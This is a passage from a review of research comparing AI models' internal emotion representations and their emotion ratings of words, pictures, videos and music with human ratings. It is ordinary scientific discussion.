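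*v*ₑ = *h̄*ₑ − *h̄*.

These vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce the problem, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions *p*₁, *p*₂, … in which those activations vary, stopping when the directions accounted for half of the variance. They then removed these directions from each emotion vector:

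*v*ₑ′ = *v*ₑ − Σ (*v*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ.

The procedure had used no human ratings up to this point. In a principal component analysis of the 171 vectors, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism and explained about a quarter of the variance. The second explained about 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. A 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian provided human ratings for 45 of the words. Across these words, the first component correlated with human valence ratings at .81, and the second with human arousal ratings at .66.

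A program could reach a correlation of about .81 with human ratings just by scoring every pleasant word 1 and every unpleasant word −1. Its scores would correlate with the ratings at √3/2, or .87, if the ratings were spread evenly along the scale, and at about .80 if they followed a bell curve. Claude's result therefore shows that its main axis separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but not that the axis also puts "ecstatic" above "pleased". To test that, a researcher would have to calculate the correlation separately within the positive words and within the negative words.

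### Other models, and the limits of 45 words

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same procedure to Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, using 205,200 new stories from Claude. Google had trained this base model only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The correlations were .72 for valence and .67 for arousal. The valence component was almost unrelated to human arousal (−.13), and the arousal component to human valence (−.02), so the two properties lie on separate axes.

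Forty-five words are too few to rank Claude and Gemma. Hollowell resampled the words 10,000 times and obtained 95% intervals for Gemma of .54 to .85 for valence and .48 to .80 for arousal. Claude's .81 for valence falls within Gemma's interval, so its apparent lead could be due to which words happen to have ratings. Gemma's two intervals also largely overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that Gemma represents valence better than arousal.

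Claude's higher correlation may not mean that it orders emotions more finely. In the scatter plot that Sofroniew and colleagues published for Claude, Hollowell sees a gap between the most positive emotions and the rest. Gemma's positive emotions form a continuous spread. A gap like Claude's raises the correlation, for much the same reason that the two-score program above gets a high one.

Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), covers base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). The valence correlation was between .71 and .78 in all six models. It hardly changed with size, from .71 in the smallest base model to .72 in the largest. Training as an assistant raised it by .05 or .06 at each size and lowered the arousal correlation, but these changes were all below the .15 minimum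 that Hollowell had set in advance for a change to count. Size had its clearest effect on the share of variance along the main axis, which fell from 31.6% in the smallest base model to 26.7% in the largest. Larger models spread the differences between emotions over more directions, so valence alone describes less of how they arrange emotions.

The six versions are not independent confirmations, because their tables of similarities between emotions agree at above .99 in every comparison Hollowell made, and Google trained the two smaller sizes partly to imitate a larger model. A different developer's model is a better test of whether the pattern is general. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used Apertus-8B, whose training data and code are public, alongside Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from a later Gemma generation. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion,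 then processed both models' stories. The human ratings came from the NRC-VAD list.

The first component's correlation with valence peaked at .76 in Apertus and .83 in Gemma. These are the best results from 31 and 40 layers, respectively, and picking the best layer inflates the result, as Gröger and colleagues showed for similarity scores. But the correlation was high across several consecutive layers, staying above .59 in Apertus from layer 22 to the last layer tested and above .67 in Gemma from layer 13 to layer 16, with both sets of stories.

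The first component's correlation with valence peaked late in Apertus and early in Gemma. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network, then rose steeply around layers 20 to 22. In Gemma, it was already high in the early layers and reached .83 at layer 16, but it fell to .14 at layer 17 and stayed at or below .21 after that.

Gemma may still have represented valence at layer 17, even though its first component stopped tracking it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole layouts, stayed at .73 or higher between every pair of Gemma's layers, so the emotions kept roughly the same arrangement. Some other difference between the stories probably became larger than the difference in valence and came to dominate the first component. The results for Apertus suggest the same thing. Its valence correlations are all between .0151 and .0154 from layer 2 to layer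 8, which would be unlikely unless one unchanging feature dominated the first component throughout. That feature could simply be story length, because Van der Ben and colleagues averaged over whole stories instead of starting at the 50th token. Many language models produce extremely large activations at the very start of a text, and these weigh more in the average of a short story than in the average of a long one.

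Results from larger story sets fit this explanation. *Gemotions*, an informal replication, used the bigger Gemma4-31B and 171,000 stories from Google's Gemini, leaving out the first 49 tokens. Its first component ran from words like "hysterical" and "terrified" to words like "optimistic" and "kind" at all eleven layers examined, from 8% to 92% of the way through the network. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found valence correlations of about .5 in the early layers, rising to about .73 in later layers. The opposite depth profiles in Apertus and Gemma may therefore reflect what the first component picks up more than where each model represents valence.

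Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the valence directions of different layers using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When Apertus processed its own stories, no two layers had a cosine above .49 in absolute value. Gemma had a few groups of layers with similar directions, mostly when it processed its own stories. With only nine stories per emotion, much of this instability could be noise, as van der Ben and colleagues suggest for Apertus. But a stable layout doesn't guarantee a stable valence axis, so anyone monitoring valence in a running model should find the direction separately at each layer.

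### Vocabulary or meaning?

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find Claude's layout surprising. They thought a simple embedding model, which turns words or texts into lists of numbers, might show similar structure if applied to the stories or even just the emotion words. Psychologists have long known that words with similar emotional associations tend to occur together, so a program that tracks only which words appear can learn a lot about valence.

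Hollowell tested Sofroniew and colleagues' guess in Gemma 2 27B. Before its first layer, a language model looks up each token in a table, which gives the same list of numbers for that token whatever the surrounding text. Hollowell built emotion vectors by averaging these numbers over each story, which ignores word order and context. The vectors correlated with human valence at .48 and with human arousal at .18, compared with .72 and .67 at layer 31. The other five versions of Gemma 2 gave similar results, with .48 to .51 for valence and no significant correlation for arousal. The guess was thus largely right for valence but wrong for arousal, which depends much more on what happens in the layers.

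The stories for each emotion use distinctive words. In the study of six versions, Hollowell split the topics in half and compared word counts. The counts from one half identified the right emotion in the other half for about 88% of the 171 emotions, and removing the emotion names did not change this result. A vector could therefore separate the emotions accurately by responding only to typical words, such as those for trembling hands or bright smiles.

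Some of Claude's responses can't be explained by a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams than for a safe 1,000, while the early layers showed no clear difference. Similarly, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar activity at the emotion word in early layers, but in late layers activity for the negated emotion fell to almost nothing. Both results come from a few hand-made examples.

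Another problem is that Claude wrote the stories it processed, so its vectors could reflect stock ways in which Claude portrays emotions. Hollowell had Gemma process Claude's stories, which shows that the layout is not unique to Claude, but not that it would be the same for human writing. Hollowell also checked 300 of the stories by hand and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. This supports the labels, but it also means that the stories are unusually plain, whereas people often write about their feelings in mixed or indirect ways.

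Hollowell also ran ordinary documents through Gemma and measured which emotion vectors became active together. The pattern of joint activity matched the similarities between the vectors at .907. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because vectors that point in nearly the same direction will tend to be active together on almost any text. For 52.6% of the emotions, the most activating token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. The passages around the most activating tokens mostly fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at locating the emotion within them.

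### Text written by people

Using human writing avoids the problem more directly. Choi and Weber did this with their labelled Reddit comments, measuring the distance between two emotions by how accurately a pairwise classifier could tell them apart from the activations. They turned these distances into a two-dimensional map for each layer, then used Procrustes fitting to align each map with the human ratings in ANEW, which covers 17 of the 28 labels. They shuffled the labels 2,000 times to see how good a fit chance would produce.

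The fit was significant at 36 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of the 32 in Mistral-7B, including its last 14, and 34 of the 80 in the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant layers in each of the smaller models and four in the largest. The match is clearly real, although the counts overstate the independent evidence because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

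It is less clear how close the match is. A significant fit can come from valence alone, as with Model B, which only separated positive from negative emotions. Choi and Weber also recorded the activations while asking the model for a label, and kept only its correct answers. The maps may therefore partly reflect the answer the model was about to give. They left out Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, which labelled too few comments correctly to analyse, so their results apply to models that can do the task to some extent.

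Choi and Weber's maps look like the V from studies of pictures and films, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. To measure how far the layout bends, they compared straight-line distances with distances along the data, which they estimated from steps between neighbouring emotions. One-dimensional maps kept neighbours together better when they used distances along the data, which raised a 0-to-1 score by about .16 in Gemma and .13 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the choice of distance made almost no difference. The layout is therefore slightly curved, but straight directions such as a valence axis describe it well enough for most purposes.

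Using the same collection of Reddit comments, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that emotions lie in a rough ring on axes for valence and arousal. For each of 27 emotion labels, they averaged Llama 3.1-8B's activations for the comments with that label and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They then asked the model to rate the labels' valence and arousal, and used as axes the two directions that best matched its ratings. Fitting the axes to the ratings pulls the emotions towards their rated positions, so the method builds in some of the agreement, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The shape also depends partly on which items are in the map, as it does with human data, and Choi and Weber's maps included neutral while Sun and colleagues' did not.

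Sun and colleagues' most informative result comes from words that were not used to find the axes. They measured where the activations for 44,728 English words from the NRC-VAD list fell on the two axes and compared these positions with human ratings. The correlation was .71 for valence and .23 for arousal, each at its best layer. A direction based on comments expressing 27 emotions therefore accounts for half of the variance in human valence ratings across a large part of the English vocabulary, most of which does not name emotions. This is stronger evidence than a similar correlation on 45 emotion words, nearly all of which are clearly pleasant or unpleasant. However, the correlation is still far below the roughly .95 found between two groups of people rating the valence of words.

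### English and Chinese

All of these comparisons use English. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added Chinese and used a different method to study the activations, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given text. Each position in this list, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, while a single number in the original activations often responds to several unrelated things.

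Wu and colleagues collected the words that people associate with each of 26 emotions, using data from a project in which volunteers name the first words that a cue brings to mind. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose features were most like those of the emotion's name. The features active for any of these words made up the language's "emotion space". They then trained a program to predict human ratings of words from the features and tested it on words it had not been trained on. The ratings came from Warriner and colleagues' existing English list and a published list of 11,310 Mandarin Chinese words.

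In both Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, the features that belonged to the English and the Chinese emotion space predicted the ratings about as well as all features together. Features that belonged to neither space did significantly worse. Predictions were better for valence than for arousal. They were also better when Wu and colleagues trained and tested the program in the same language than when they trained it on English ratings and tested it on Chinese ones, or the reverse.

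These results show that some of the information about valence takes the same form in both languages, but not that a small set of emotion features represents it. In the main Gemma analysis, the English emotion space contained 8,249 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, or about half, so many of them must have uses unrelated to emotion. Wu and colleagues also report that valence and arousal are the main dimensions of the emotion space, but the method they used to map it relied on human emotion labels to decide which words should be close together, so some of this arrangement came from the labels.

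"Cultures" in the title refers only to the English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking people who supplied the ratings and word associations, and the design cannot separate culture from language. The weaker predictions across languages have at least two possible explanations. The models may represent the two languages somewhat differently, or the two groups of raters may disagree about some words, in which case a lower score would be correct. The agreement between the two groups' ratings of the same words would be the natural upper limit for scores on this test.

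### Why arousal matches less well

In nearly all these comparisons, the match with human ratings is worse for arousal than for valence. The scores for Apertus, Gemma-4-E4B and Llama come from each model's best-scoring layer, while those for Claude and Gemma 2 come from a layer chosen in advance.

| Study | Model | Text used to find the directions | Words compared | Valence *r* | Arousal *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
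| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | stories by Claude | 45 | .81 | .66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2, six versions | stories by Claude | 45 | .71 to .78 | .36 to .67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | stories by Apertus | up to 171 | .72 | .21 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | stories by Gemma | up to 171 | .76 | .45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | stories by Apertus | up to 171 | .79 | .20 |
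| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | stories by Gemma | up to 171 | .83 | .43 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Reddit comments | 44,728 | .71 | .23 |

People agree less about arousal than about valence, which lowers the highest correlation a model could reach. If two groups' average ratings correlate at *R*, a model that predicted the true averages perfectly would correlate with either group at about √*R*. With the earlier figures for English words, this limit is √.95 = .97 for valence and √.76 = .87 for arousal. Disagreement among raters can therefore explain about .10 of the .48 gap in Sun and colleagues' test.

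Sun and colleagues attribute their low arousal score to missing context. They argue that a word's pleasantness is more or less part of its meaning, but how activated an emotion is depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply. Hollowell's results with the lookup table fit this account, since arousal was almost absent from isolated tokens and appeared only after the layers had combined them. But missing context cannot be the whole explanation, because the people who rated the words had no context either and still agreed with one another at .76. Perhaps people imagine a typical situation when they see a word such as "ambush", and a model's activations for a lone word include less information about such situations.

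Arousal may also be present in the activations but spread over several directions. In Sun and colleagues' emotion vectors, the best single component correlated with arousal at .54, while a combination of components reached .87. These correlations used Llama's own ratings of the labels, and human ratings gave an even better fit. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell got .67 from the second component, .75 from the second and third together, and .89 from a larger combination. Some of this improvement comes from fitting several adjustable weights to only a few dozen emotions. Sun and colleagues' arousal axis, which already combined several components, scored only .23 on the 44,728 words.

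Results from single components depend heavily on the number of emotions. Hollowell repeated the Gemma analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the number Sun and colleagues used. In two out of three sets, arousal was no longer mainly on the second component. The median correlation fell to .43, and the middle half of the results ranged from .19 to .65. With few emotions, the second component depends on a handful of words. Results also vary with the choice of norms. The same component correlated with arousal at .67 in Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, .64 in NRC-VAD and .50 in Warriner and colleagues' list, though these lists also cover different words.

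Results for arousal depend on the layer, too. In Gemma 2 27B, the second component's correlation with arousal was .47 at layer 17, −.41 at layer 26 and .67 at layer 31, and it was consistently positive only from layer 27 onwards. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, despite a figure almost identical to Claude's. In the smallest base version, the correlation rose from .50 to .66 from one layer to the next. That increase is nearly as large as the difference between the smallest and largest models, so the difference is not good evidence that bigger models represent arousal better.

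The stories have a similarly large effect. Switching from stories by Apertus to stories by Gemma doubled the arousal correlation in both of van der Ben and colleagues' models but changed the peak valence correlation by only .04. Apertus also did better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the cause is probably something in the stories, not a match between the model that generated them and the model being tested. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and mention more physical signs of it, such as a racing heart, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a low arousal correlation may only mean that the stories were about equally intense.

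The choice of stories, layers and emotions can explain why the arousal scores in the table vary so widely, but it explains much less of the gap between valence and arousal in the two studies with thousands of words. Wu and colleagues trained their program directly on human arousal ratings, used many features at once, and averaged over several layers, but it still predicted arousal less well than valence. Some of that remaining gap must come from disagreement among raters. Researchers could test how much comes from missing context by having people rate the arousal of the same words inside sentences, then comparing the model's activations for each word with and without its sentence.

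## Do models judge the emotion in images and videos as people do?

For pictures and videos, researchers mostly compare models' stated ratings, rather than their activations, with human ratings. Ogg and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four smaller models on the word list ANEW and on two collections of photographs with human norms, OASIS and NAPS (the Nencki Affective Picture System). They averaged each model's answers over twenty runs.

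GPT-4o's average ratings of the OASIS pictures correlated with the human averages at .89 for valence and .81 for arousal, and they formed a similar V. For the words, the correlations were .90 for valence, .79 for arousal, and between .89 and .93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Ogg and colleagues conclude that models fit a framework of five emotions better than one of valence and arousal, but the difference comes from arousal alone, since valence matched about as well as the five emotions did.

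A confound such as brightness could explain part of this agreement, but probably not most of it. According to *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, GPT-4 did only slightly worse when it rated written descriptions of the pictures, which leave out most of the light and colour.

### Averages without the spread

GPT-4o matched people's average ratings, but its twenty answers about a picture varied less than people's answers do. A model that gives a middling score on every run will match the average for a picture that people rate very differently.

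People differ considerably in how they rate the same picture. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) reports that the median standard deviation of OASIS ratings is 1.09 for valence and 1.68 for arousal, on seven-point scales. If ratings followed a bell curve, about 36% of people would rate a typical picture more than a point away from its average valence, and about 55% more than a point away from its average arousal.

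A researcher who treats runs of a model as participants will therefore be overconfident. The standard error of an average is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of ratings. With *s* = 1.68, twenty people give an average arousal rating with a standard error of about 0.38. If a model's answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, twenty runs would give a standard error of 0.07. The model's average could still be a point away from the human one, and more runs would shrink the standard error without reducing that difference.

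*Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad, 2026) tested whether Qwen2-VL-7B, a small and by now old model, could answer as different people when rating the beauty of photographs and paintings. The model was given a short profile of each real rater, with details such as age, education and experience of art, but it still put between 34% and 56% of its answers on a single value. One real rater gave a photograph 1 out of 10, while the model gave it 8 with every profile. This was partly because the model was set to always give its most likely answer, but the profiles also contained little useful information. Using them to predict how far new raters would depart from the crowd worked less well than assuming the same departure for everyone. A person's ratings of other images, by contrast, explained 18 to 31% of the variation.

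A larger study found a similar problem when models rated the valence of emotional pictures rather than beauty. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 models rate all 900 OASIS pictures as a young, a middle-aged and an older adult, and also with no age given. They compared the answers with the original ratings from 822 people. Sixteen of the models gave lower valence ratings on average as an older adult than as a young one. The effect was largest for 54 pictures that carry a warning about sensitive content but are pleasant to people on average. Answering as an older adult lowered the models' ratings of these pictures by 0.85 points, while real older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger ones did.

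Only 41 of the participants were 60 or older, so the second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.86. Ridoy and colleagues therefore also used participants of all ages to estimate the effect of age on each picture's rating. After they controlled for how pleasant each picture is overall, the models' age effects correlated with the human ones at between −0.03 and 0.09. Because the human data are noisy, the highest correlation possible was about 0.60. The models' age effects correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.43 on average, which suggests that the models share a stereotype of how older people feel.

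### Newer models on the same pictures

Ridoy and colleagues tested 17 models, including some newer than GPT-4o, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With no age given, the models' valence ratings of OASIS pictures correlated with human ratings at .84 to .92, with a median of .89, the same as GPT-4o's. For arousal, the correlations ran from .53 to .71, below GPT-4o's .81. There is no sign of progress on arousal, but the lower correlations don't show that models have become worse, because Ogg and colleagues averaged twenty GPT-4o answers per picture, while Ridoy and colleagues used one answer from each model.

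Disagreement among raters explained part of the gap between valence and arousal for single words, but it explains very little here. About 103 people rated the arousal of each OASIS picture, with a standard deviation of 1.68, so the standard error of each average is about 0.17. That is small compared with the range of the averages, 1.69 to 5.72. A model that perfectly predicted how arousing people find each picture on average should correlate with these ratings at well above .9, so the models are missing something about arousal that people share.

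All 17 models also exaggerated the differences between pictures. When Ridoy and colleagues fitted a line predicting each model's valence ratings from the human averages, the slopes were between 1.04 and 1.39. With a slope of 1.2, a model typically rates two pictures 1.2 points apart when people rate them one point apart. A correlation does not reveal this exaggeration, or that a model's ratings can vary too little from run to run.

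In *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash's valence ratings of NAPS pictures correlated with people's at .93 but were off by an average of 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. An application that only needs to rank pictures could use such ratings as they are, but one that hides every picture below a certain valence would first have to correct them against human ratings.

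Nowicki and colleagues tested 16 models in all, using NAPS, the older International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and LAI-GAI, a library of AI-generated pictures. They ran the older commercial models in October 2025 and added newer ones in March 2026, so two generations of Google's Gemini can be compared.

| Scale | Pictures | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Two halves of the human raters |
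|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | IAPS | .84 | .87 | .97 |
| Valence | NAPS | .90 | .93 | not available |
| Arousal | IAPS | .52 | .58 | .85 |
| Arousal | NAPS | .70 | .74 | not available |
| Arousal | LAI-GAI | .41 | .39 | .69 |
| Surprise | IAPS | .45 | .59 | .92 |
| Surprise | NAPS | .63 | .82 | not available |

Ratings of surprise improved most, while ratings of arousal improved slightly for the photographs and not at all for the generated pictures. The cause is unclear. Gemini 3 Flash reasons in writing before it answers, which the older model did not do in this test. Its training data are also more recent and may include more of the published ratings. The older model refused to rate 88 pictures, so the two columns do not cover exactly the same items.

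Surprise is hard to judge from a photograph because it depends on what the viewer expected. Anger is also hard to judge because it usually follows from what someone did, which a still picture rarely shows. Anger was the top-rated emotion for only 7 of the 504 NAPS pictures. Some of the errors may also come from the rating scales. People gave high surprise ratings to an IAPS photograph of two nude men, and Nowicki and colleagues suspect this was partly because the scales had no better label, such as sexual arousal.

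### Whole sets of videos

Asanuma and colleagues compared models with people on two sets of video clips whose viewers had reported their own feelings. The first, from Koide-Majima and colleagues (2020), has 550 clips with sound, averaging about 15 seconds. Each of 166 Japanese annotators rated the clips on one or two of 80 emotion categories, such as nostalgia or eeriness, with four people per category. They watched every clip and moved a mouse to show how well the category matched their feelings.

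Asanuma and colleagues gave the same clips to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is no longer current, and asked it in Japanese how strongly people might feel each emotion. Each clip then had two lists of 80 numbers, one from people and one from Gemini. The distance between two clips was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. To measure how well people agree with one another, the researchers split the four annotators for each emotion into two pairs and averaged each pair's ratings.

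| Measure | Two human groups | People and Gemini | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for a single clip | .313 | .374 | about .01 |
| Correlation between dissimilarity matrices | .859 | .558 | about 0 |
| Clips matched with themselves | 16.36% | 2.36% | 1.01 to 1.23% |
| Clips matched within the same category | 66.18% | 50.5% | 17.3 to 19.4% |

The last two rows come from Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which uses only the distances between clips. It paired 90 of the 550 clips correctly between the two human groups and 13 between people and Gemini, when chance would give about six. The categories are ten groups of clips that Asanuma and colleagues formed from the human ratings. Matching Gemini's layout to the human one placed about half of the clips in the right category but rarely paired a clip with itself.

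The comparison in the first row favours Gemini, which appears to agree with people better than people agree with one another. The human figure compares two groups that each average only two people per emotion, so both sides are noisy, whereas Asanuma and colleagues compared Gemini with the average of all four people. By the same variant of the Spearman–Brown formula as before, a perfect model could reach about .69 against the full group, and Gemini's .374 is a little over half of that. For the matrices, the formula gives a limit of .96, and Gemini's .558 is again a little over half. The formula is only a rough guide for distances, but it suggests that Gemini falls short by a similar margin on both measures.

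The way the annotators divided the work probably explains much of why the human groups agree so poorly on single clips but so well on structure. An annotator who scores "tension" generously raises that emotion on all 550 clips. This distorts each clip's profile but has less effect on the distances between clips, because they all shift together. Gemini rated all 80 emotions itself, so its ratings don't mix different people's habits, but its errors on particular clips misplace those clips relative to the others.

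Gemini did much better on some clips than on others. For the 100 clips on which its ratings were closest to people's, its matrix correlated with theirs at .938, compared with .965 between the human groups. Although this selection favours Gemini, only 17% of these clips matched with themselves, compared with 41% between the human groups.

The second set is Cowen and Keltner's 2,185 video clips. The clips are silent and last about five seconds, and 9 to 17 viewers chose which of 34 emotions each one made them feel. An emotion's score is the share of viewers who chose it. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used nearly all of these clips to compare models with brain scans. In the study by Asanuma and colleagues, the matrices from people and Gemini correlated at .555, almost the same as for the first set. Matching put 54.6% of clips in the right category but paired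 only 1.69%, or about 37 clips, with themselves. The matrix correlation with people was .486 for GPT-4.1 and .229 for Molmo-7B-D, a small open model. These scores have no human benchmark because Cowen and Keltner published only averages.

Neither analysis used a rating scale for valence. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025) notes that each clip in the second set also has ratings from nine people on valence and 13 other features, but Asanuma and colleagues used only the emotion categories. The matrices therefore mix valence with finer distinctions between emotions, and the match on valence alone could be better than the score of about .56.

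### When context decides valence

Gemini's ratings were closest to people's on clips where the emotion was clear from a single frame, such as a kitten with its owner, a needle piercing skin, or a woman with long black hair and a white dress approaching in the dark. Many of its worst errors were on clips whose meaning depends on what happens next or on how the people in them are related.

In one clip, a man kisses a pregnant woman on the neck and then pushes her violently against a wall several times. Viewers reported negative emotions, but Gemini gave high scores to "romantic" and "sexy". In another, a player offers a teammate a high-five and the teammate ignores it. Viewers mostly felt awkward, while Gemini predicted interest and admiration. Both scenes contain a gesture that is usually pleasant, but the context makes the scenes unpleasant, so a model that relies on the gesture will wrongly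 predict positive valence.

In the third example, a person on a sled narrowly misses a car. Viewers mostly reported relief, while Gemini's strongest prediction was amusement. Both emotions are pleasant, so Gemini's answer would be roughly correct on a test of valence alone. But relief makes sense only if the viewer has noticed the danger. A model could score well on valence in this case and still be unsuitable for an application that has to recognise accidents.

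Asanuma and colleagues picked these examples from the 25 worst-scoring clips in each set, so the examples do not show how often missed context causes low scores. Some of the other clips were ambiguous for people too, such as a film trailer with a couple in a decaying city, so their low scores may reflect disagreement among viewers. GPT-4.1 received only six stills from each of the short silent clips, yet its average correlation for a single clip was .538, close to Gemini's .553 with the full video, which fits the idea that the models relied on single frames. A better test would give one model a single frame and then the whole clip, and check whether its ratings change when people's do.

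### Newer models and video

Suominen (2026), in *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, also asked what viewers feel, using 48 rating scales and two sets of videos, one of 234 and one of 120. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with the human averages at .71 and .77 overall. Grok 4.1, a later model from xAI that Suominen tested in January 2026, reached .65 and .68. The newer model did no better, but the two models come from different companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress within either one.

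Suominen also compared GPT-4.1 with groups of five people. In the larger set, the model's median correlation across the 48 scales was .65, slightly above the .62 between two such groups. But as with Gemini's apparent advantage, the model was compared with the average of all ten raters, while the groups were compared with each other. A perfect model's correlation with that average could have reached about .87. GPT-4.1 did better relative to individuals, since a single person's ratings correlated with the average of the other nine at only .43. A researcher who can afford only one rater per video would probably do better to use GPT-4.1.

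Unlike Asanuma and colleagues' .558, Suominen's highest figures, .84 and .88, measure agreement on how the 48 scales correlate with one another, for instance whether videos that score high on fear also score high on anxiety. A model's ratings can reproduce those correlations from general knowledge of emotions and still be wrong about many individual videos. The scales also fell mostly into a pleasant and an unpleasant group, so valence alone would produce much of the agreement.

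Two other 2026 tests suggest that inferring emotions from events remains difficult. One of them, *EmoTrans*, tests perceived emotion by asking about the feelings of people shown in a video. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.7 at detecting whether a person's emotion changes but only 38.3 at identifying the emotions involved. Part of that gap may arise because detecting a change is presumably a yes-or-no question, which is easier to guess. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.8 and 26.8 on the same tasks, so identification has improved noticeably. Predicting a person's next emotion barely improved, from 26.2 to 28.5.

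*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tests seven models on material that lacks some of the usual cues, such as the face. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 46.6 out of 100. The study also graded the models' explanations. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 6.70 for describing the scene but 5.32 for inferring the emotion from it, and GPT-5 mini showed a similar gap, with 5.91 and 4.42. These gaps are consistent with models recognising a kiss or a high-five but missing what it means in context. However, the main grader was Qwen3.5-Plus, one of the seven models tested, and it may have applied a stricter standard to emotions than to scenes.

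Models helped to label much of the new video material, so it can't establish whether models judge emotion as people do. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divided 15,087 videos into 36,908 segments to track how a viewer's feelings change. Human ratings supplied three candidate emotions for each video, but a Qwen model chose the emotion for each segment and wrote the explanation, and two other models checked the results. If the labelling model mistook an ignored high-five for a friendly one, a newer model that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

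## Do models hear emotion in music as listeners do?

Instrumental music contains no gesture or event to interpret, so listeners judge its valence from the sound and from what they know about the style. Researchers usually train a program to predict listeners' ratings from a numerical description of the sound, then test it on other music, whereas for pictures and videos they usually ask a finished model for its own ratings. As with the probes used on language models, a high score doesn't mean that a model would sort music by valence without training on human ratings.

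### What listeners supply

DEAM, one of the standard collections, holds 1,744 clips of 45 seconds and 58 full songs, mostly from Western popular genres. Aljanaki, Yang and Soleymani built it over three years and describe it in *Developing a benchmark for emotional analysis of music* (2017). Paid online workers, joined in 2015 by a few listeners in a laboratory, continuously rated the valence and arousal that the music expressed as it played, with separate ratings for each. They also gave each clip one overall rating per scale. The continuous ratings took about 13 seconds to converge, so the tests exclude the first 15 seconds of them.

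PMEmo consists of 794 choruses from pop songs. According to *User independent Emotion Recognition with Residual Signal-Image Network* (2019), at least 10 of the 457 listeners rated each chorus, both twice a second and as a whole, and sensors recorded their skin conductance. *Joint Learning of Emotions in Music and Generalized Sounds* (2024) describes these ratings as emotional experiences, which suggests that listeners rated what they felt, but other studies treat the ratings as the emotion listeners perceived in the music. A model trained on both DEAM and PMEmo may therefore be learning two different targets.

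Koh, Cheuk and colleagues (2022) gathered far more ratings of far fewer songs for the third collection, *MERP*. They kept data from 277 people, nearly all in the United States or India, who moved a cursor over a square with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. Each of the 50 main songs has ratings from about 47 people, and the collection records each rater's age, country, favourite genre and musical training.

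Listeners don't agree well on how emotion changes during a song. Aljanaki and colleagues measured agreement in DEAM with Cronbach's alpha (*α*), which estimates how closely the listeners' average trace would match the average from a second, similar group. As with word ratings, the highest correlation a program could reach is about √*α*. The table compares this rough limit with the best correlation among the leading programs in each year's public competition.

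| Year | Arousal: *α* | Limit | Best program | Valence: *α* | Limit | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | .28 | .53 | .31 | .28 | .53 | .19 |
| 2014 | .31 | .56 | .35 | .20 | .45 | .20 |
| 2015 | .66 | .81 | .66 | .51 | .71 | .15 |

Individuals agree even less than these group figures suggest. With ten listeners and an alpha of .28, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about .04 between two single listeners. In 2015, with five listeners per song, that correlation was about .28 for arousal and .17 for valence. Aljanaki and colleagues attribute the improvement to the laboratory listeners, full songs, and letting people hear each song before rating it. Some of the remaining noise comes from variation in each person's own ratings. *Memo2496* (2025), which presents a newer collection rated by music specialists, cites research in which the same listener's ratings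 differed by about 8% from one occasion to the next.

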